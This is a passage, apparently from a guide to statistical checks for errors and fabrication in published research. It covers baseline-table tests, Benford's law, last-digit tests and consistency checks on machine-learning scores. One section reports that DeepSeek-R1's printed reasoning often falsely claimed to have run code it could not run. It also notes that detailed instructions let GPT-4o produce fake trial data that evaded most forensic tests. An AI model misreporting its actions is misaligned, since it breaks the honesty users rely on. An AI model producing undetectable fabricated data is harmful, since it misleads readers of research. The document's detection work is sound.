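The model raises far fewer false alarms in most situations, but it misses 84% of the tables with overly similar groups, even though half of the values in those tables were copied from one group to the other. This is a serious weakness, because a cautious fabricator is likely to make groups too similar. The absolute value of t cannot fall below zero, so it takes many rows to show that a table's t values are all too close to zero, whereas one huge difference is enough to flag a table for groups that differ too much.

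Combining several trials by the same author helps to detect problems. Barnett applied the model to the first ten trials by Yuhji Saitoh, another anaesthetist whose work Carlisle had found suspicious. With percentages included, the model gave a probability of a problem close to 1 from the first trial onwards. The p-value test, restricted to means and SDs, was no longer significant once all ten trials were combined (p = .09).

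Barnett then used a program to extract the baseline tables of 2,245 published trials. The model flagged 18.3% as too different and 3.6% as too similar. Many of the most extreme cases came from mistakes in the extraction, in the papers themselves or in the selection of studies. In one, the program split "15,170 (7,213)" into three numbers. In another, the paper labelled proportions as percentages, so every value looked close to zero. A third was not a randomised trial, and its researchers had matched the groups by age and sex.

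A few flagged tables did contain strikingly similar groups. In one, all 12 t values lay between −0.7 and 0.5. For 12 independent rows, the chance that every t is within 0.7 of zero is about 1 in 2,800. Finding one such table among 2,245 would not be surprising, though it would look damning if only one trial had been checked.

Another improvement is to replace the uniform distribution with one taken from real trials. *Data integrity of 14 randomised controlled trials* compares baseline p-values with those that Bolland and colleagues collected from a large number of trials believed to be authentic. This comparison accounts for the usual effects of rounding. But some of the reference trials may be faulty, and a trial with unusually correlated variables can still look suspicious.

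Normal-looking results are also easy to overinterpret. Levayer and colleagues (2023), in *Characteristics of baseline frequency data in spinal RCTs*, checked the categories in the baseline tables of spine surgery trials, found no sign of widespread non-random allocation, and suggested that readers could generally assume the trials were genuine. A reassessment, *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* (2025), objects that such checks can reveal errors and improbable patterns, but that only an investigation can establish whether there was fraud.

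Passing the test does not show that a trial's data are genuine either. Someone who invents patients with a random number generator and divides them into groups at random will produce a baseline table with the amount of variation expected by chance. The fabrication may still be detectable in the individual records. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020) compared what individual records reveal with what summary tables show.

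## Checking digits with Benford's law and last-digit tests

People who invent measurements have to choose every digit, and they have habits in how they do it. Digit tests look for these habits in a large collection of numbers, either raw data or values copied from many tables. A checker can compare the first digits with a pattern called Benford's law, or test whether the last digits are evenly spread.

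### First digits and Benford's law

In many collections of numbers, small first digits are far more common than large ones. Benford's law gives the probability that a number begins with the digit d, ignoring any zeros at the start:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30.1% | 17.6% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% |

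If a town of 1,000 people grows by 10% a year, its population begins with a 1 for more than seven years, until it reaches 2,000. It begins with a 9 for just over a year, as it grows from 9,000 to 10,000, and then begins with a 1 again. During the growth from 1,000 to 10,000, the population begins with a 1 for 30.1% of the time.

The same proportions appear on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. The distance from 1 to 2 is 30.1% of the distance from 1 to 10, and the distance from 10 to 20 is the same share of the distance from 10 to 100. So if data spread smoothly over several powers of ten, each digit appears as the first digit in roughly the proportion shown in the table.

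Data confined to a narrow range don't follow Benford's law. A mean on a scale from 1 to 7 cannot begin with 8 or 9. Adults' ages seldom begin with 1, percentages stop at 100, and the accuracies of a good image classifier mostly begin with 8 or 9. Crone and Green (2025), in *Tools of the data detective*, recommend the law only for sets of at least 250 continuous measurements with little rounding, ideally ranging from 1 to 100,000. They think psychological data rarely qualify. The mathematician Theodore Hill proved that if the law holds for the areas of lakes in acres, it also holds, on average, in square metres, so Crone and Green are wrong to list dependence on the unit of measurement as a weakness.

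Diekmann (2004), in *Not the First Digit! Using Benford's Law to Detect Fraudulent Scientific Data*, checked whether published results follow the law. For each of several statistics, he collected about a thousand first digits from tables in the *American Journal of Sociology*. Unstandardised regression coefficients fitted well, with 30.7% beginning with a 1. Such a coefficient estimates how much an outcome changes when another variable rises by one unit, so its size depends on the units and can vary widely. Means, SDs and correlations fitted much worse.

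Even the coefficients deviated significantly from Benford's law in a later sample of 1,457 from the same journal (p = .007). The largest deviation was for the digit 5, which began 10.1% of them instead of the expected 7.9%. In a sample this large, a small deviation is enough to produce a significant result, and nobody suspects the journal's authors of coordinated fabrication.

### Last digits

Benford's law also covers later digits, but their frequencies differ much less. The expected frequency of the second digit falls from 12.0% for 0 to 8.5% for 9, and fourth digits are practically uniform.

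The last digits of a measurement are often close to uniform even if the first ones don't follow Benford's law. In *Check Rightmost Digits for Uniform Distribution*, the US Office of Research Integrity, which deals with misconduct in federally funded health research, gives the example of a radioactivity count of 5179. Repeat counts might be 5118 and 5134. The researchers have recorded the count more finely than they can repeat it, so the last two digits are mostly noise, and all ten digits are about equally likely in the final place.

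Last digits also occur about equally often when values vary widely between people. For bell-shaped data, an SD of five steps in the last digit is enough to keep each digit's frequency within 0.2 percentage points of 10%. Weights with an SD of 12 kg, recorded to the nearest 0.1 kg, have an SD of 120 steps.

To test whether last digits are uniform, the checker counts how often each one occurs and calculates the chi-square statistic:

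χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected

The sum runs over the ten digits, and the expected count for each digit is a tenth of the total. There are nine degrees of freedom because the tenth count follows from the other nine and the total. If the digits are uniform, χ² exceeds 16.92 5% of the time.

### How many numbers the test needs

Suppose a fabricator slightly avoids round numbers, so that 0 and 5 each end 6% of the invented values and every other digit ends 11%:

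| | 200 numbers | 800 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected count for each digit | 20 | 80 |
| Count for 0 and for 5 | 12 each | 48 each |
| Count for each other digit | 22 | 88 |
| Contribution of 0 and 5 to χ² | 2 × 8²/20 = 6.4 | 2 × 32²/80 = 25.6 |
| Contribution of the other digits | 8 × 2²/20 = 1.6 | 8 × 8²/80 = 6.4 |
| χ² | 8.0 (passes) | 32.0 (fails) |

The habit is the same in both columns, but χ² grows in proportion to the number of values. With exactly these shares, χ² crosses the threshold at 423 numbers. Real samples fluctuate, so a person with this habit would fail the test about 45% of the time with 200 numbers and 80% with about 390. A pass is therefore evidence against a habit this mild only if the paper contains around 400 or more suitable numbers.

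A cruder fabricator, who never ended a number in 0 or 5 and used the other digits equally, would cross the threshold with 68 numbers. With fewer than about 50 numbers, the expected counts are too small for the 16.92 threshold to be reliable. Mixing genuine values with invented ones makes detection much harder. If only half the numbers come from the mild fabricator, the deviation halves and the test needs four times as many numbers, or about 1,700.

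The baseline table of the invented blood pressure trial contains 16 means and SDs, which are too few for a useful digit test. Most single papers have the same problem, so digit tests are mainly useful for raw data or for many papers by one author.

### How people invent digits

In *Data fabrication*, Mosimann, Wiseman and Edelman (1995) asked people to make up three-digit lottery numbers and try to make the digits random. Many could not produce a uniform distribution. Across 8,280 digits, the order from most to least popular was 1, 2, 3, 6, 4, 9, 7, 0, 8, 5. Participants did best in the leftmost place, but doing well in one place did not predict doing well in another.

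These people knew that randomness was the goal. A fabricator has to consider whether the leading digits give a believable result, but may ignore the rest. Diekmann's experiments at the University of Berne are closer to this situation. He asked students in statistics courses to invent four-digit regression coefficients supporting the hypothesis that higher unemployment benefits prolong unemployment. In the first two experiments, 23 students made up ten coefficients each. The coefficients' first digits did not differ significantly from Benford's law (p = .22 and .054), but their second digits did (p = .001 and .005).

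The third experiment asked for 100 coefficients per student, so that Diekmann could test each person separately. Only four of the 14 finished in the 35 minutes or so allowed, and together the students produced 882 coefficients. These are the numbers of students whose digits deviated significantly from the law:

| Digit | All 14 students | The 11 with at least 45 coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 3 |
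| Second | 10 | 9 |
| Third | 12 | 10 |
| Fourth | 13 | 11 |

The right-hand column leaves out three students with 26 coefficients or fewer, too few for a reliable chi-square test. The pattern is the same without them. A first-digit test would have missed most of the students, because people who invent coefficients favour small first digits without being told to.

The experiments are less informative about false alarms. Diekmann checked only the first and second digits of genuine coefficients, so he only assumed that their third and fourth digits would pass. In *Benford's Law and Fraud Detection*, Diekmann and Jann (2010) later called it very doubtful that the law can separate manipulated estimates from genuine ones, and asked for more research on error rates.

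ORI describes two misconduct cases in which investigators had a better standard of comparison, genuine numbers from the same laboratory. In one, a researcher's notebook contained both real and fabricated radioactivity counts. Investigators knew which were fabricated because nobody had cut the corresponding spots out of the experimental sheets, so no machine could have counted them. The last digits of the fabricated counts were significantly uneven, and those of the real counts were not. In the other case, notebooks supported every column of a published table except one, and only that column failed the last-digit test. Comparing numbers from the same laboratory rules out many innocent explanations, since the same instruments and rounding habits should affect both sets. ORI doesn't report how often the comparison finds nothing.

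*Potential COVID-19 test fraud detection* describes a pilot study of 907 test centres that had claimed reimbursement, of which 512 had enough days of data for a last-digit test. The test flagged 8 of the 93 centres that conventional checks had found suspicious (8.6%) and 44 of the other 814 (5.4%). The two methods may detect different kinds of fraud, but the overlap would also be this small if many of the flags were false.

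Looking only at the last digit also discards information. *Number-Bunching* (Simonsohn, 2019) reports uneven last digits and means that were too similar in the raw data of a study on factory workers' use of hand sanitiser. It proposes a further test that measures how often whole values repeat.

### Innocent causes of uneven digits

A blood pressure gauge with a mark every 2 mmHg gives only even readings if nurses read it to the nearest mark. People who report their own weight often round it. *Assessing the reliability of self-reported weight for the management of heart failure* uses the last-digit test to measure this rounding. The researchers divided each reported weight by five and looked at the remainder. Accurate weights should leave the remainders 0 to 4 equally often, so about 20% of them should end in 0 or 5, and any excess suggests rounding.

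Rounding produces too many 0s and 5s, whereas the participants inventing lottery numbers used 5 least of all. A checker should therefore look at which digits cause a high χ². Uniform last digits can also be suspicious. The prices in Smeesters' T-shirt study included too few multiples of five for real buyers, but about as many as uniform last digits would produce, so they could have passed a last-digit test.

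Last-digit tests can also mislead when applied to summary statistics. Because of granularity, the mean of 20 whole-number ratings always ends in 0 or 5 when printed with two decimals, and the mean of 25 always ends in an even digit. A long enough table of such means will fail the test even if the data are genuine. Dropping final zeros also distorts the result, because the checker counts the 4 in 3.4 instead of the 0 in 3.40.

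The choice of test also matters. One paper claimed that the last digits of 610 test statistics and 181 p-values in the journal *Nature* were unevenly distributed, and blamed poor rounding. *Error in statistical tests of error in statistical tests* points out that the first paper used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which is not valid for categories such as digits. A correct analysis found no significant unevenness in either set.

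### Digits from language models

Language models also choose some numbers more often than others. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, prompted 18 families of openly available models for a random whole number between 1 and N and calculated the exact probability of each answer. In 15 families, Ansari could compare a base model, trained only to continue text, with a version further trained to follow instructions, and the instruction-tuned version was less random every time. When choosing from 1 to 30, the base version of Google's Gemma 3 4B spread its choices fairly evenly, while the instruction-tuned version almost always chose 17.

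For the range from 1 to 100, the typical tuned model gave multiples of 10 almost no probability and other multiples of 5 only 16% of their fair share. Base models gave both roughly their fair share. Ansari found no similar pattern in the human research cited in the paper, which covers people choosing a single number. But Mosimann and colleagues' participants also underused the digits 5 and 0, though probably much less.

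A preference for one digit in single answers may be a poor guide to the digits in a whole table. When researchers asked 1,770 people for a number between 0 and 9, 28.4% said 7, and 7 was also the most likely answer to "between 1 and 10" in 28 of Ansari's 33 tests of tuned models. But 7 ranked only seventh in the long series of invented lottery digits. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked models for series of ten numbers from 0 to 10. The tuned models were still at least about ten times further from uniform than the base models, as measured by chi-square.

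Language models show a different bias when they calculate. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found that the digits in a large collection of training text closely follow Benford's law. They then gave six open models arithmetic problems whose correct answers contained every digit equally often, and the models produced too many small digits. The digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits in Mistral 7B's answers, instead of 10%, and the first wrong digit in an incorrect answer closely followed Benford's law. If a model's guesses follow the same pattern when it invents results, those results will tend to pass a first-digit test, as most of the Berne students' did. A last-digit test would need about 3,800 numbers to detect 1s at 12% with the other digits equally common.

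Unlike the researchers in these three experiments, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) asked for research data. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, they had GPT-4o produce 12 datasets for fictional trials of eye treatments, and their forensic tests found repetitive last-digit patterns seven times. Most signs of fabrication disappeared once they gave the model detailed instructions for avoiding them. *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?* reports unevenly distributed second and third digits in two variables of an earlier ChatGPT dataset. This is weaker evidence, because genuine measurements that lie in a narrow range can also have unevenly distributed second digits.

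How well a last-digit test detects numbers made up by a language model depends largely on whether the model writes them itself or gets them from a program. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) read the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 printed before giving a random number. In more than 60% of cases the reasoning included a plan to use a Python function, and it often included a false claim to have run the function, which the model had no means of doing. A model that can run code could draw the numbers from a real random number generator, and their last digits would then show none of the model's own preferences.

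Other features may still reveal fabricated data. *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets* describes 6,166 surgical patients generated by GPT-4o. Their weights ranged from 45 to 149 kg, with a mean of 97.43 kg, close to the range's midpoint of 97 kg. Mean age, height and length of operation also fell almost exactly halfway between their extremes, as they would if a program had made every value in the range equally likely. Real patients' weights cluster well below 97 kg, with a long tail of heavier people.

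## Checking the scores in machine-learning papers

A machine-learning paper usually reports how well several programs perform on a test set, a collection of items with known answers that were not used in training. The tests described so far can check little in such a paper, because it rarely contains rating scales, groups of patients or t-values. In *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) examined 101 papers about predicting which parts of software contain bugs, and only 46 used significance tests. Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019) note in *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* that computer scientists seldom report such tests in the APA format that statcheck needs.

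Going by the medians in the audit, a typical study still reports 150 results, because it compares five programs on ten datasets with three scores. Many of these results depend on each other or on the size of the test set.

### Accuracy as a count

Accuracy is the share of test items that a program gets right. It is a whole number divided by the number of items, so the GRIM calculation applies to it. Suppose a test has 198 questions, and the authors report either a single run or the average of four runs, which has a denominator of 4 × 198 = 792:

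| Reported accuracy | Right answers out of 198 | One run | Right answers out of 792 | Average of four runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96.0% | 189.98 to 190.18 | Possible (190) | 759.9 to 760.7 | Possible (760) |
| 96.2% | 190.38 to 190.58 | Impossible | 761.5 to 762.3 | Possible (762) |
| 96.4% | 190.77 to 190.97 | Impossible | 763.1 to 763.9 | Impossible |
| 96.5% | 190.97 to 191.17 | Possible (191) | 763.9 to 764.7 | Possible (764) |

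A wrong percentage reported to one decimal has about an 80% chance of failing the consistency test if it comes from one run, but a 21% chance if it is the average of four runs. Reporting that average to two decimals would raise the chance to 92%. With 10,000 test items, even two decimals don't help, because every two-decimal percentage is possible.

The checker needs to know how many runs the authors averaged and whether they left out any questions, for instance because the program's answer was unreadable. The calculation also assumes that no answer receives partial credit.

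### Scores from one confusion matrix

Many programs sort items into two classes, such as "has the disease" (positive) and "does not" (negative). A confusion matrix counts their right and wrong decisions for each class. Schmidt's table of statcheck's correct and mistaken flags was one. The following matrix comes from an example by Kovács and Fazekas (2023) in *mlscorecheck*, which describes their free Python package of the same name:

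| | Classified as positive | Classified as negative |
|---|---|---|
| 100 positive items | 81 true positives (TP) | 19 false negatives (FN) |
| 1,000 negative items | 150 false positives (FP) | 850 true negatives (TN) |

Papers seldom print the matrix itself. They report scores calculated from it:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all items = 931/1,100 = .8464
- Sensitivity, also called recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 81/100 = .81
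- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP) = 850/1,000 = .85
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 81/231 = .3506
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 162/331 = .4894

F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one number, which is low if either of them is low.

Suppose a paper reports only accuracy, sensitivity and F1. If the checker knows that there were 100 positive and 1,000 negative items, only the numbers of true positives and true negatives are unknown. The first can be anything from 0 to 100 and the second anything from 0 to 1,000, so there are 101,101 combinations. If none of them produces all three scores after rounding, the scores are impossible.

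In *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, Fazekas and Kovács (2023) describe a faster method, which can handle millions of items. The program goes through the possible values of TP and calculates the range of TN that each score allows. The scores are possible if, for some TP, all the ranges contain the same whole number. (If there are fewer negatives than positives, the program goes through TN instead.)

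Kovács and Fazekas then change the accuracy to .8474, and the package reports an inconsistency. This example doesn't really need the other two scores, because 1,100 × .8474 is about 932.1 and no whole number is close enough. An accuracy of .8473 shows better what the combination adds:

| Reported accuracy | Right answers | TN if TP is 81 | Resulting F1 | With a reported F1 of .4894 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
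| .8464 | 931 | 850 | .4894 | Possible |
| .8473 | 932 | 851 | .4909 | Impossible |
| .8474 | None | – | – | Impossible |

Some relations hold even if the paper doesn't give the size of the test set. F1 always lies between precision and sensitivity. Accuracy always lies between sensitivity and specificity, because it is their average weighted by the size of each class. Rearranging that average gives the share of positive items:

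share of positives = (specificity − accuracy) / (specificity − sensitivity)

In the example this is .0036/.04, or 9%, which matches 100 out of 1,100.

### Errors in bug-prediction papers

Studies of bug prediction report different scores, which readers cannot compare directly. Bowes, Hall and Gray worked on this problem in *Comparing the performance of fault prediction models which report multiple performance measures* (2012) and later in *DConfusion*, a method that uses relations of this kind to turn reported scores back into a confusion matrix. The reconstruction also reveals errors. For example, a checker can use precision, sensitivity and the false positive rate to calculate the share of the software's parts that contained bugs, then compare it with the known share in the dataset.

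Shepperd and colleagues applied the tool to 2,456 results from 49 papers. They found 262 (10.7%) inconsistent and could not check 715 for lack of information. (Their text gives 823, but only 715 fits the other counts in their table.) Of the results they could check, 15% were inconsistent. One paper contributed 751 results and the median paper only 12, so a few papers may have had a large effect on this rate.

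Sixteen of the 35 papers that reported enough detail had at least one inconsistent result. Shepperd and colleagues also found seven papers that ran many significance tests without fully correcting for their number. One paper had both faults, so 22 of the 49 papers contained an error.

Fazekas and Kovács object that DConfusion can raise false alarms because it ignores how authors average their scores. This probably explains few of the 262 cases, because Shepperd and colleagues let recomputed scores differ from the printed ones by up to .05. In Fazekas and Kovács's example, two ways of averaging gave a precision of .7606 and .7465, which is within that margin, though the gap can be larger when the averages come from small, uneven parts of a dataset. Shepperd and colleagues did not establish what caused the 262 cases, but Destefanis and colleagues mention that DConfusion had flagged results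 in an earlier set of papers, whose authors confirmed a typing error.

### Averages over folds

When a dataset is small, researchers often use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five parts called folds, train the program on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until every fold has been the test set. If they add up the counts from all five folds before calculating the scores, a checker can treat the whole dataset as one test set.

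More often, they calculate each score separately for every fold and report the average. Trying every combination is then impractical. Even with only ten positive and ten negative items in each of five folds, there are more than 10 billion. Fazekas and Kovács instead use integer programming, a method for finding whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear conditions. For the average sensitivity, the condition is

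reported value − ε ≤ (TP₁/p₁ + TP₂/p₂ + … + TP₅/p₅) / 5 ≤ reported value + ε

Here p₁ is the number of positive items in the first fold, TP₁ is the number of them that the program classified correctly, and ε is the allowance for rounding. Accuracy and specificity add similar conditions. The solver either finds counts that satisfy all the conditions or shows that none exist. In one example, each fold has about 100 positive and 200 negative items, and the averages are .7391 for sensitivity, .8741 for specificity and .8290 for accuracy. These three averages are consistent with each other, but they would not be if the accuracy were .8280.

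The method cannot handle average precision or F1, because the unknown counts also appear in their denominators. It also requires the number of positives and negatives in each fold, which papers rarely give. If the researchers spread both classes evenly over the folds, the method can calculate these numbers. Otherwise it has to test every possible division, and there are 673 of these for 30 positive and 300 negative items in five folds.

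### Preterm births that were too easy to predict

One public dataset contains electrical recordings of the uterus from 300 pregnancies, 38 of which ended in preterm birth. Several studies claimed to predict these births almost perfectly. In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (2020), Vandewiele, Dehaene, Kovács and colleagues traced the results of 11 papers to misuse of oversampling.

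Oversampling adds artificial cases of the rarer class, generated from the real ones, to give the program more examples to learn from. Researchers should do this only after setting the test cases aside. If they do it first, some artificial training cases are near-copies of test cases, and other artificial cases end up in the test set. Vandewiele and colleagues demonstrated the problem on random data with nothing to predict. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a program ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores .5. The AUC was .95 when they oversampled before setting the test cases aside and .48 when they oversampled afterwards.

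They then rebuilt the methods of all 11 papers, which meant programming more than fifty features of the recordings. They came close to the published results only when they oversampled before the split. One paper had reported an AUC of .994, and the rebuilt version scored .993 with that mistake and .624 without it. Without the mistake, the 11 methods scored between .47 and .62.

Fazekas and Kovács later found signs of the same mistake in one of these papers from its scores alone. The paper reported an accuracy of .9447, a sensitivity of .9139 and a specificity of .9733. The formula for the share of positives gives .0286/.0594, or 48%, but only 13% of the pregnancies ended in a preterm birth. The paper also mentioned increasing the number of positive cases to 244 by oversampling, which would make them 48% of the total alongside the 262 negative cases.

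The formula is only approximate for scores averaged over folds, so Fazekas and Kovács tested all 918 ways of dividing the 38 positive and 262 negative cases into five folds. None could produce the reported scores. With 244 positive cases instead of 38, they soon found a division that could. The scores therefore cannot have come from testing the program only on the original cases, as proper cross-validation requires.

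Kovács and Fazekas overstate what their package can do when they write that it can replace the laborious rebuilding of all 11 methods. The calculation covers one paper, and seven of the 11 results that Vandewiele and colleagues compared were AUCs, which this method does not test. The calculation also works only because the artificial cases changed the composition of the test set. If researchers generate artificial cases from the whole dataset but test the program only on real ones, the scores will be consistent even though information about the test cases has leaked into training.

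### Retinal images and skin lesions

Consistency tests can also reveal choices that a paper doesn't report. Programs for retinal vessel segmentation label the pixels that belong to blood vessels in photographs of the retina, and researchers usually compare these programs on the same 20 test images. Each photograph shows the retina as a disk, and the dark background around it makes up about 30% of the pixels. The background contains no vessels and is easy to classify correctly, so including it in the scores raises accuracy and specificity.

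Most papers didn't specify which pixels they had used, but the two options involve different numbers of negative pixels, so one can often work out from the scores which was used. In *A new baseline for retinal vessel segmentation* (2021), Kovács and Fazekas tested the scores from 100 papers against both options. About 30% of the scores fitted neither, and each of the others fitted only one. They concluded that the rankings in about 100 papers relied on scores that were not comparable.

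A score in such a ranking can be correct for the pixels its authors chose, but the comparison is flawed because a program can move up the ranking through the background alone. The scores that fitted neither option are harder to interpret, since they could result from misprints or another undocumented choice.

Fazekas and Kovács also tried the tests on ten highly cited papers about classifying skin lesions. Three were unsuitable, two had no inconsistencies, three had a handful that might be typing errors, and two had serious ones. One of the last two reported accuracies higher than both sensitivity and specificity, which is impossible, and swapping the labels did not resolve the problem. The other reported averages, weighted by class size, of scores calculated with each class in turn as the positive one. Sensitivity calculated this way equals accuracy, so the numbers were possible but did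 not mean what readers would expect.

### Regression scores

When a program predicts a quantity, such as a price, there is no confusion matrix. The mlscorecheck package can still check three common scores against each other: the mean absolute error (MAE), the mean squared error (MSE) and r², the share of the variation that the program explains. The MSE cannot be smaller than the square of the MAE, so an MAE of 2.0 rules out an MSE of 3.5. The value of r² equals 1 minus the MSE divided by the variance of the true values. If that variance is 10 and the MSE is 4, r² has to be .60.

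### Gains, averages and repeated runs

Authors also calculate some numbers from others in the same table, and a reader can repeat the calculation. Suppose a new method raises accuracy from 71.3% to 74.8%. The gain is 3.5 percentage points, or between 3.4 and 3.6 allowing for rounding. It is also a 4.9% increase over the old accuracy and a 12.2% reduction in errors. A checker should try all three calculations before calling a "12% improvement" wrong.

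Averages across tasks are just as easy to check. Scores of 62.4, 71.3, 80.1, 55.8 and 90.6 have a mean of 72.04, and rounding in the individual scores can shift it by at most 0.05. If the table gives 73.0, the checker can multiply the gap by the number of tasks to find that the scores add up to about five points less than that average requires. Perhaps the authors reran one task, got 80.1 instead of 85.1, and forgot to update the average. Alternatively, they may have given larger tasks more weight, which the checker can test if the paper states each task's size.

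Many programs involve chance, so researchers run them several times with different seeds (starting values for the random number generator) and report the mean and SD. With only a few runs, the SD can take very few values. For three runs on 198 questions, the smallest SD above zero is 0.29 percentage points, which occurs when two runs tie and the third differs by one question. An SD reported to one decimal place for these runs cannot be 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.7 points.

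But NumPy, a widely used Python library, divides by N instead of N − 1 unless the user changes the setting. With division by N, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 are possible and 0.3 is not. Only 0.1 is impossible with both formulas.

The best run's score also sets a minimum for the SD. If three runs average 84.0% and the best reached 86.0%, the other two average 83.0%, and the SD must be at least 1.7 points. A small SD is not suspicious in itself, because every run uses the same questions. With 198 questions and an accuracy of 96%, the choice of questions alone creates a standard error of 1.4 points, but the SD between runs can be much smaller.

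### Missing details and scores that are not counts

The size of the test set is often uncertain. Of the 101 papers that Destefanis and colleagues audited, a third did not identify their data precisely and only 19 linked to their code. Even when the dataset is well known, the authors may have removed items or drawn their own random test set.

Undocumented averaging can make correct scores look impossible. Suppose a program sorts 20 cats and 10 dogs, and recognises every dog but only half of the cats. Precision is 1 for cats and .5 for dogs, and sensitivity is .5 for cats and 1 for dogs. Both scores average .75, and for a single class those values would give an F1 of .75. But F1 is .67 for each class, so the average F1 is .67. A checker who doesn't know that the scores are averages would flag the F1 as inconsistent.

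Other scores have no useful granularity. AUC, which 55% of the classification papers in the audit used, is essentially the fraction of pairs of a positive and a negative case that are ordered correctly. The preterm dataset has 38 × 262 = 9,956 such pairs, so practically any three-decimal AUC is possible.

Language models are often evaluated by their loss, which measures how poorly they predict a text. Loss can take any positive value, so a checker can't tell from that number alone whether it was misreported. If a paper also reports perplexity, which is usually *e* raised to the power of the loss, the two can be checked against each other. For example, a loss reported as 2.00 implies a perplexity between 7.35 and 7.43.

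Some researchers ask a language model to rate other models' answers. If the ratings are whole numbers and there are only a few dozen of them, GRIM can test their mean. If the researchers instead weight each possible rating by the probability the model assigns to it, the scores are continuous and GRIM doesn't apply.

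## Deciding what a failed test means

In a variation on the invented sleep study, the paper gives three mean ratings for the 20 people with a fixed bedtime: 5.26 for sleep, 4.74 for alertness and 5.11 for mood. All three fail GRIM, and the checker has to find out why.

The first thing to rule out is a mistake by the checker. It takes a minute to confirm the three numbers, the type of rating, the number of questions behind each mean and the N. Automated flags also need checking. Barnett's program flagged a table that compared patients who had responded to a treatment with patients who had not. Nobody had randomised those groups, so there was no reason to expect them to be alike.

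Three failures in one group suggest a shared cause. All three means are possible for 19 people, with totals of 100, 90 and 97, so one person's answers may be missing. On its own, this match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the checker could try several sample sizes. Some N between 15 and 25 would fit three arbitrary means about 8% of the time. A t-test elsewhere in the paper with 37 degrees of freedom instead of 38, for example, would be better evidence.

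One missing person can change the conclusion. Suppose the 19 sleep ratings have an SD of 1.15, and the free-bedtime group still has a mean of 4.40 and an SD of 1.27. The difference is significant, with t(37) = 2.22 and p = .033. But it would not be significant if the twentieth person had answered 3 or lower and been included. The checker has good reason to ask the authors who is missing and why, and to request the individual ratings. A short list of ratings is easier to share than a whole dataset and would be enough to settle the question.

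### How many flags to expect by chance

Suppose a checker runs 200 independent tests on a sound paper, each with a false positive rate of 1%. The paper has an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of failing at least one. On average, a sound paper will fail two, and about one in 20 will fail five or more.

To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the checker would have to lower the threshold for each test from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 4,000. The tests would then miss more real faults. A reader who sees only the one striking result can't make this correction, so a checker should always report how many tests they ran and how many the paper passed.

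The calculation applies only to tests for implausible values. With GRIM and similar tests, a single wrong assumption can cause many failures, so it makes more sense to count the separate causes than the failures.

### Why rare faults produce mostly false alarms

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged papers that really are faulty. It depends on the test's sensitivity, its false positive rate and the share of papers that are faulty, called the base rate:

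PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a test catches 80% of faulty papers and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. Among 10,000 papers, it would produce these results:

| Base rate | Faulty papers flagged | Sound papers flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 2% | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| 0.2% | 16 | 499 | 3% |

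The test has the same sensitivity and specificity in every row. At a base rate of 2%, even a test that caught every faulty paper would have a PPV of only 29%, because the 490 false alarms would remain.

A failed test can be strong evidence of a reporting error but weak evidence of fraud, because reporting errors are common and fabrication is much rarer. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* puts the share of researchers who have been involved in misconduct at around 2%, though it says the figure is likely to be higher for clinical trials. The share of papers affected may be lower, since someone who once invented data may have published dozens of honest papers.

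### Tests that fail together

A flag from the test in the table multiplies the odds that a paper is faulty by 80/5, or 16. At a base rate of 2%, the odds rise from 2:98 to 32:98, which is the 25% in the table. A flag from a second test with the same error rates would raise the odds to 512:98 and the PPV to 84%, but only if the two tests flag sound papers independently of each other.

Often it wouldn't. A single misprinted SD can make a group's spread look odd and also produce a t that doesn't match the reported one. Correlated variables in a baseline table also tend to look odd together. Suppose two tests each give p = .01. This is how often both would give a result at least that extreme in a sound paper:

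| Relation between the tests | Both at .01 or below |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 10,000 |
| Correlation of .6 | about 1 in 530 |
| Same test run twice | 1 in 100 |

Multiplying the p-values gives the top row whatever the relation. With a correlation of .6, that exaggerates the evidence almost twentyfold.

The product of several p-values is not itself a p-value, even when the tests are independent. Ten p-values of .5 are unremarkable, yet their product is below .001. Stouffer's method corrects for the number of tests, but not for correlations between them. Proschan and Shaw present their diagnostic for baseline tables only as a reason to investigate further.

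### Researchers who fabricated data on request

Calculating a test's predictive value requires knowing its sensitivity, which is hard to measure because few fabricators confess. Hartgerink and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*, got around this by paying researchers to invent results for well-known experiments. They then checked whether statistical tests could distinguish the invented results from genuine ones for the same experiments.

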